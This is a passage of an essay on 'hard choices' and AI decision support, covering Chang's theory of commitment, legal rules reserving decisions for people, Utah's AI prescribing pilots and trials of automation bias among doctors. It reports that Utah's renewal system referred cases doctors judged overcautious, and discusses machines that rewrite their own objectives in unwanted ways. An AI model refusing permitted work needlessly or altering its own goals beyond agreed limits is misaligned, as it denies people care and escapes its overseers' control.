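An app like this could also change the values it asks about. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards a personal focus. If that happened to the cancer patient, he might commit to whatever suited him best, then remember a few days later how much his family's peace of mind mattered to him. The app should probably ask him again before he signs a consent form.

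### Commitment and drift

When the system hands the choice back, the person still has no option that is better than the others. Chang thinks the person can respond in two ways. He can commit, by putting himself behind some feature of an option, which gives him a new reason to choose it. Or he can drift, by intentionally choosing an option without putting himself behind it. In Chang's example, someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person to spend her life with, but if she drifts into a relationship with him, he is still only on a par with Tom or Dick.

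The cancer patient might decide to keep his life as it is for as long as he can and accept the blood tests that this requires. On Chang's theory, he now has more reason to choose monitoring than surgery. Or he might have the operation because the surgeon has a free slot on Thursday and it is easier to say yes, in which case he has drifted. Chang doesn't regard drifting as irrational, but in *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she says it would be a shame.

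Laitinen and Sahlgren make the idea of creating a reason by an act of will less mysterious by comparing it to a promise or a contract, which also gives someone a reason he didn't have before. But a promise usually binds because another person can hold you to it, while the patient can release himself from his commitment whenever he likes. Still, people do stick to plans they could drop, and treat having adopted them as a reason to carry on.

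Laitinen and Sahlgren also argue that a commitment can create new hard choices. In the panel example, suppose the man's commitment to his present life rules out the higher weights and narrows his range from 2–4 to 2–2.5. With 24% leakage after surgery, all his scorers now favour monitoring, so the choice is no longer hard. If his surgeon then offers an operation with 22% leakage, the choice becomes hard again, because the scorer at 2 still favours monitoring but the one at 2.5 favours surgery.

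This is less of a problem than it sounds, because committing to something leaves fewer hard choices of this kind, even if it doesn't get rid of them. Before his commitment, the choice was hard for any leakage figure between 20.4% and 29.8%. Now it is hard only between 20.4% and about 22.8%.

People's commitments can change, which complicates the idea that the algorithm should learn from each one. A hiring committee that once preferred the more experienced of two candidates may not always want to do so. A man who committed to monitoring at 62 may feel differently when his PSA rises at 67. If the system has narrowed his range of weights without telling him, it will present the later choice as easy and never ask him to decide. It would be safer to show him the old commitment and ask whether he still holds it.

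No system can observe a commitment directly, either. An app can record that a user pressed "I commit", but this is weak evidence that he committed, because a man who drifted into a treatment may press the same button and have the same treatment as a man who committed to it.

### Tossing a coin

Chang says it is never *intrinsically* permissible to toss a coin in a hard choice, meaning that nothing about how the options compare permits it. She does allow tossing one in several situations that people confuse with hard choices. If you are completely uncertain, you are in effect choosing between two black boxes. If the options can't be compared, reason can't guide the choice between them. If the question is vague, you may settle arbitrarily what the words mean.

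Outside considerations, such as saving time, may still permit an arbitrary pick. That narrows Chang's dispute with Wang, who sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona. Chang could agree that a traveller with a busy week may toss a coin, but she would add that he has a reason not to, which his lack of time outweighs. Wang denies that the traveller has any such reason. Both think that tossing a coin is usually out of place when someone is deciding what to do with his life.

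Chang's position is hard to reconcile with what she says about drifting. A drifter also chooses without committing, and she considers that a pity rather than a mistake. If a patient may have surgery because there is a slot on Thursday, it is unclear why he may not have it because a coin came up heads. She could reply that the drifter chooses the operation himself. But a patient who flips a coin also chooses to follow the result, and he can ignore it if he realises he was hoping for tails.

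Chang's rule would also be difficult to build into a machine. Wang's panel gives the same output, a split, whether the options are on a par, incomparable or only vaguely ranked. Chang's theory would let the machine toss a coin if the options were incomparable or vaguely ranked, but not if they were on a par. Applying the rule would therefore require settling a dispute that philosophers haven't settled. Laitinen and Sahlgren's simpler suggestion, to treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and pick one, may deserve a closer look.

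In ProtecT, 1,643 men let the trial assign their treatment at random, which is very like a coin toss. Unlike ordinary patients, they could help later patients by taking part. Chang could also say that they faced uncertainty rather than parity, because nobody knew at the time which treatment was better. Even so, their example counts against the idea that leaving a serious personal choice to chance must be degrading. The random assignment was acceptable because the men knew about it and had agreed to it.

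A program that picks at random more than once needs a safeguard. Suppose it picks between the refined operation and monitoring on Monday. If it picks monitoring, it picks again on Tuesday, this time between monitoring and the original operation. Overall, the man has a one-in-four chance of ending up with the original operation, although he could have had the refined one, which is better. The program can avoid this by recording the options it has turned down and never picking anything worse than one of them. A person who has thought about Monday's choice would probably notice the problem without being told.

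### When there is no time to ask

Handing the choice to a person works for prostate cancer treatment because the patient has weeks to decide. Wang argues that this fails for systems designed to act quickly or without human input, such as those used in driving, algorithmic trading, and some medical and military settings.

People can sometimes make such choices in advance. A surgeon can't wake a patient during an operation to ask how much function he would give up for a better chance of removing the whole tumour, so she asks him beforehand. A car's owner could choose settings in the same way. Laitinen and Sahlgren object that new hard choices can still arise on the road, and that designers can't make anyone else's commitments for them. They compare a designer who tries this to someone who builds a faulty voting machine, which takes a decision away from the voters without being a vote.

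That is a strong objection to calling a factory setting the driver's commitment, but a weaker one to having a factory setting at all. A car's makers have to give it some way to choose between two acceptable paths, and a public rule or a random pick within an agreed range could be acceptable without expressing anyone's deepest values.

Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that whether we delegate a choice to AI should depend on the structure of the choice, not on its stakes or on whether it is personal. Structure matters because asking a machine for the right answer makes no sense if there isn't one. But the stakes matter too, since most people would happily let an app pick a holiday city even if the choice was hard.

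Chang argues in the Cherwell interview that small delegations add up. Her interviewer had suggested that an AI which can't recognise hard choices would decide badly only in those, and would do fine in the easy ones, which are most choices. She compared such an AI to well-meaning parents who choose your career, your city and your spouse. Each choice may be good, but you would become the person they wanted. This is her most convincing argument against leaving hard choices to a default, though it applies better to careers and treatments than to lane changes, because a driver doesn't become a different person when his car passes a cyclist slightly earlier than he would have.

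### Machines that change their own objectives

When a choice must be made too quickly to hand back to a person and is too serious to settle by coin toss, Wang also sees some reason to want a machine that can resolve it by changing its own objectives, as people do when they rethink what matters to them. He sets out what would count for and against this but doesn't endorse it.

One argument for having machines resolve hard choices, rather than pick at random, is that a machine can't be accountable for a random pick, because randomness breaks the causal link between its internal state and what it does. If people ever want to hold machines accountable for hard choices, the machines will have to resolve them. Wang calls this a big "if", and most philosophers seem sceptical. Even if the machine isn't accountable, a hospital that installs a program to pick treatments at random is responsible for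 installing it, and patients can complain to the hospital.

Wang also thinks such machines might be easier to trust and easier to align with values that can't be traded off at a precise rate. But a machine that can revise its objectives may revise them in ways nobody wanted, and its decisions would be even harder to explain than those of current machines. Some trade-offs may also be for people to make, whatever machines can do. Resolving a hard choice requires only limited changes, such as moving a weight within a permitted range, but Wang warns that the difference between limited and dangerous changes may be small.

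The panel shows how awkward that line is. A program might find its scorers split and then narrow its own range from 2–4 to 2–2.5, which would settle the choice in favour of monitoring. If it narrowed the range by following a rule that engineers wrote, the engineers settled the choice when they wrote the rule. If it narrowed the range at random, chance settled it. Wang would count the program as resolving the choice only if it had changed its objectives in something like the way people do, without a designer's purposes governing the change. But that independence also makes such a machine dangerous, so a safer version would be less able to do what people wanted it for.

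It also wouldn't help the man with prostate cancer, who would still find neither treatment better even if the machine came to prefer monitoring. Chang makes a similar point about prediction in the talk that Cheng describes. A machine might correctly predict that a person would commit to one option, but if it acts on the prediction and he never commits, its values will diverge from his. The argument is weaker for a trading program or a car, where there may be no particular person whose commitment is missing. But in those cases a random pick within limits that people have agreed on would usually be enough, and wouldn't require a machine that rewrites its own goals.

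## Which decisions are reserved for people, and how well human review works

Chang wants a machine to hand a decision back to a person when the choice is hard. Lawmakers also reserve some decisions for people, but they mostly choose those decisions by industry or by how serious the consequences are. They also tend to assume that a person who reviews a machine's advice will catch its mistakes. Experiments on doctors only partly support that assumption.

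### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Even if a program chose treatments as well as any doctor, there could still be reasons to leave the decision to a person. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares diagnosing cancer with sentencing criminals. A patient mainly wants the diagnosis to be right and has little reason to care whether a doctor or a program made it. But a defendant sentenced by a machine seems to lose something, even if the sentence is less biased than a judge's would have been.

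He loses someone who can answer for the decision. He can expect a judge to give reasons he understands, and other people can hold her to account for them. A court could publish every step of a program's procedure without giving him reasons of that kind, because machine learning works so differently from human reasoning. He also has standing as the judge's fellow citizen. Tasioulas thinks the rule of law depends on reciprocity between citizens, which a machine can't take part in.

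The 62-year-old man with prostate cancer faces both kinds of decision. He wants whatever finds his tumour most reliably. But if his insurer decides against him and refuses to pay for surgery, he can reasonably expect a person to explain why.

The choice between surgery and monitoring is different again, because he can make it himself. Tasioulas argues that when several options are reasonable and none is best, people develop their tastes and characters by choosing among them. The philosopher Atay Kozlovski makes a similar point in Tech Policy Press, comparing a person facing a hard choice to an author writing the next line of their own story rather than a detective looking for the right answer. He concludes that people who delegate hard choices to AI turn themselves into marionettes. That seems too strong for small choices, but not for decisions about a career or marriage.

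These reasons don't all support giving the decision to the same person. The value of deciding for oneself is a reason to let the patient choose, but not a reason to let his doctor choose for him. Answerability matters most when someone else makes the decision. Human review may neither let the patient decide nor make anyone answerable. If a doctor who has never met the patient glances at his file and approves a program's choice of surgery, the patient hasn't decided anything, and the doctor can't really answer for the decision.

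### Delay, cost and human error

Keeping a person involved can also make treatment more expensive and delay it. A doctor's accountability is of little benefit to a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for the doctor's approval. A visit to an American dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), while an app that prescribes acne creams costs about $5 a month, plus about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicine. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, mentions patients who have trouble renewing prescriptions because of cost or a shortage of clinicians.

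People are also inconsistent. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between judges or employers "noise" and hope that algorithms can reduce it. Tasioulas replies that some of this variation may be reasonable. Kahneman and his co-authors treat bail mainly as a prediction of whether the accused will run away or reoffend, so they neglect how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused's dependants. If no single way of balancing these considerations is best, two judges can differ without either being wrong.

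Tasioulas admits that defendants have a claim to be treated alike, and that there may be no best balance between consistency and judgement. In medicine, variation in treatment is easier to defend when it comes from patients' different values than when it depends on which doctor they happened to see.

Doctors don't always improve on AI's performance, either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians using GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks than those without it, but took longer and didn't reliably beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but physicians using AI again weren't clearly better than the AI alone. If newer models improve relative to doctors, accuracy will become a weaker reason for keeping a doctor involved, and the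 case will depend more on having someone answerable for the decision and on patients' interest in deciding for themselves.

### What the law reserves

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that another law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

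Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee sign everything. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, and a woman who had been refused a loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A hospital that nearly always followed a program's score might therefore not escape Article 22 just because a doctor signed the form, though a court could well treat a doctor's judgement differently from a bank's.

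Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems the law classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling people to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even after those dates, Article 14 won't generally require a person to make the decision.

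California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower. Health insurers may use AI to review claims, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. This fits the argument about answerability, because a patient whose insurer refuses to cover an operation has a person to argue with.

None of these three rules depends on whether a choice is hard. Each applies to decisions that almost anyone would find easy:

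| Rule | What triggers it | An easy decision it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant effect on someone, without real human involvement | Refusing a large loan to an applicant with no income |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk system | Treating a heart attack before a sprained wrist |
| California's SB 1120 | An insurer denying, delaying or changing care | Refusing to pay for a treatment that can't work |

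The man with prostate cancer could ask a chatbot to choose between surgery and monitoring and then follow its recommendation. Although his choice is hard, these rules don't require anyone to return the decision to him, because he is already the legal decision-maker.

Kozlovski would say it is wrong to sort decisions by consequences and sector, because we already let algorithms make high-stakes ones, such as trading shares, driving cars and deciding who gets a bank loan. Loans are an awkward example, because the SCHUFA ruling gives Europeans some protection in lending. Lawmakers also have a practical reason to sort decisions this way. A court can check whether an insurer refused to pay for an operation, but it would struggle to check whether two treatments were on a par for a particular patient.

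### One recommendation or a list of options

A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule relates more closely to the structure of the choice. A 2016 law excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, so its developers don't have to meet the FDA's device requirements. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the agency's final guidance from January 2026, explains which software qualifies.

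The software must meet four criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes the two that matter most here. The software must be meant to support a professional or give her recommendations, and it must let her review the basis for those recommendations herself, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, a common complaint was that this forced developers to add artificial alternatives when medical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. In the 2026 version, the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for a single recommendation "if only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software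 otherwise meets the criteria.

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has changed only when it plans to enforce the law, not how it interprets it. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* concludes that software giving one recommendation therefore still counts as a device if other appropriate options exist.

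Under the rule, a program could probably recommend only surgery for a burst appendix without counting as a medical device. For the man with prostate cancer, surgery and monitoring are both appropriate, so a program that recommended only one would count as a device. The rule roughly separates preference-sensitive decisions from others, but it doesn't single out hard choices.

The rule has other gaps. The FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", and National Law Review notes that the agency hasn't said how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. A developer who thought monitoring too risky could leave it out and treat that view as a medical fact, although it is partly a value judgement. The order of a list can also steer people, as it did in Watson for Oncology. Classifying software as a device doesn't reserve the decision for a person. Once the developer meets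 the FDA's requirements, the software may still recommend surgery to everyone.

### Prescriptions that no clinician writes

Most American states assume in their medical laws that a licensed human issues every prescription, according to the law firm Quarles in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. But Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive legal requirements so that companies can test AI. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

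The system covers about 190 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of review. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, only a random sample. In every phase, the system must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients can ask for one.

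In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its AI prescribing pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a new clinical assessment. The state refused, mainly because doctors were still checking every case. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who judged the referral overcautious in 31% of them.

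Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would have held back about 65 of those until they had more information, such as a lab result. In the final phase, most of those 65 would go straight to the pharmacy unless the system had improved. That would not necessarily be dangerous, since at an earlier stage the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the known disagreements between the system and doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

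A second pilot goes further. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began offering first prescriptions for acne in Utah. Its software studies a scan of the patient's face, scores the acne, considers the patient's medical history and picks one of eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* says the pilot excludes severe acne, pregnancy and weakened immune systems, and that two doctors review every prescription at first. HealthDay sets out how the checks shrink:

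| Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Before each prescription goes out |
| Next 400 | Weekly, after the prescriptions have gone out |
| Everyone after that | Monthly, for at least 10% of prescriptions |

Each prescription carries a clinician's name at every stage, although no clinician writes it. A patient with a bad reaction would know whom to complain to, but in the last stage that clinician may never have seen the case. The same problem affects Doctronic's pilot. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher quoted by TechTarget, says the contract is unclear about the company's accountability if its errors injure patients. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, so an injured patient may be compensated without getting an explanation from anyone.

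Utah sorts decisions by medical risk, which is sensible for acne treatments. A patient choosing between a gel that works faster and one that causes less peeling might find neither better, but she can switch next month. Renewals are more difficult because a hard choice can look routine. Suppose an antidepressant has improved a man's mood but reduced his interest in sex, and he finds neither continuing nor stopping better. The system has to ask about new side effects and whether the drug still works. If he says the drug works and the side effect isn't new, he may get another 90 days of tablets without anyone asking whether he still wants them.

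### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

The doctors in Utah reviewed the AI's recommendation on each renewal and worked from information it had gathered. Their 91% agreement may therefore partly reflect automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The report mentions an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

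*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested this with doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the model's ordinary recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

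| | Ordinary advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These are averages over all six cases, so they understate the effect of wrong advice. If the errors didn't affect the three cases with correct advice, the second group got about 62% of the three cases with wrong advice right, compared with about 90% in the first group. Using the trial's adjusted difference, the second group's figure would be nearer 54%. So wrong advice seems to have led these doctors to miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have got right roughly three times in ten, or slightly more. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

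*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a way to make doctors more careful. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on the average accuracy rating from three other kinds of language model. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The warnings probably helped, but this score doesn't measure how many wrong recommendations the doctors accepted.

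*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
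|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong. They might have made some of those mistakes without the suggestion, so the table doesn't show exactly how often they followed it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) discusses a stricter measure, which counts only cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer.

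Showing the reasoning behind a recommendation may not help much. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. Experience may help, as it did with the mammograms. But *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that less experienced physicians improved with a model's suggestions, while specialists didn't. The doctors who benefit most from AI advice may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

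These experiments on wrong advice all tested factual mistakes, and none gave doctors a recommendation that was medically sound but didn't suit the patient's values. Doctors might catch such a recommendation more or less often than a factual mistake. A doctor can catch a wrong diagnosis because a symptom or lab result doesn't fit, but nothing in the man's file contradicts a recommendation of surgery. However, she may have firmer views about treatment than about an unfamiliar diagnosis, and so be harder to sway.

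Researchers could find out with a similar design. They could describe a patient who dreads leakage and would accept a higher risk of metastases to avoid it, then have the program recommend surgery with accurate figures. Doctors who agreed would be making a mistake by the patient's own standards. To test a hard choice, the researchers would need to describe a patient who finds neither treatment better, then show half the doctors a recommendation for surgery and the other half a recommendation for monitoring. If most doctors endorsed whichever recommendation they saw, the program would in effect be choosing the treatment, and an accuracy score wouldn't reveal this because neither answer is wrong.

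The traffic light from the 2026 trial might not help in such cases. It depends on other models flagging a problem, and in the study of 50 medical dilemmas, models tended to agree with one another more than physicians agreed with one another. If the doctor wrote down what matters to the man before either of them saw the program's advice, they could check the advice against those notes.

### How people judge the designers

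When reviewers miss bad advice, more of the responsibility falls on the people who built the system. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) studied whether people judge those builders by the same standards as a person or machine making the decision directly. They gave 1,002 American adults a trolley problem in which a mine train is about to crash and kill the four people on board unless it is diverted onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Each participant read one of four versions and answered two yes-or-no questions.

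| Whom participants judged | Permissible to divert the train | Should divert the train |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot much alike, and the 5.6-point gap on the second question could easily be chance. Mentioning the engineers made a bigger difference. The share who thought the engineers should program the robot to divert the train was 13.4 points lower than the share who thought the robot should divert it. Chen and Xie conclude that developers could aim for one of three standards: how a person should act, how a machine should act, or how a designer should make a machine act.

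The evidence for a separate third standard is weaker than that suggests. The clear differences are between the version that describes the robot without mentioning its designers and the versions that mention them. The share of participants who thought the engineers should choose to divert the train was 7.8 percentage points lower than the share who thought the repairman should, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). Most participants also approved of diverting the train in every version.

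Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the drop. Programming the robot turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, which people may find more troubling than a single decision. Or people may object to giving a machine such a task at all. Researchers could separate the two by asking about engineers who write the same rule for human repairmen. If people objected just as much, the problem would be the rule rather than the machine. That would matter for organ allocation, where the hard choice is which rule to adopt and a computer only applies it.

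The experiment wasn't designed to study hard choices, and Chen and Xie acknowledge that yes-or-no answers can't capture inner conflict. Even so, there are signs of conflict in the results, since 89 of the 333 people who called diverting the train impermissible also said that it should happen.

The study also used a runaway-train scenario, which is very different from a decision in a cancer clinic, and all the participants were American. Patients rarely hear about the engineers who set a program's weights, much like the participants who read about the robot alone. If the effect carries over to treatment recommenders, patients may accept a trade-off between leakage and metastases that they would have questioned if they had known somebody chose it.
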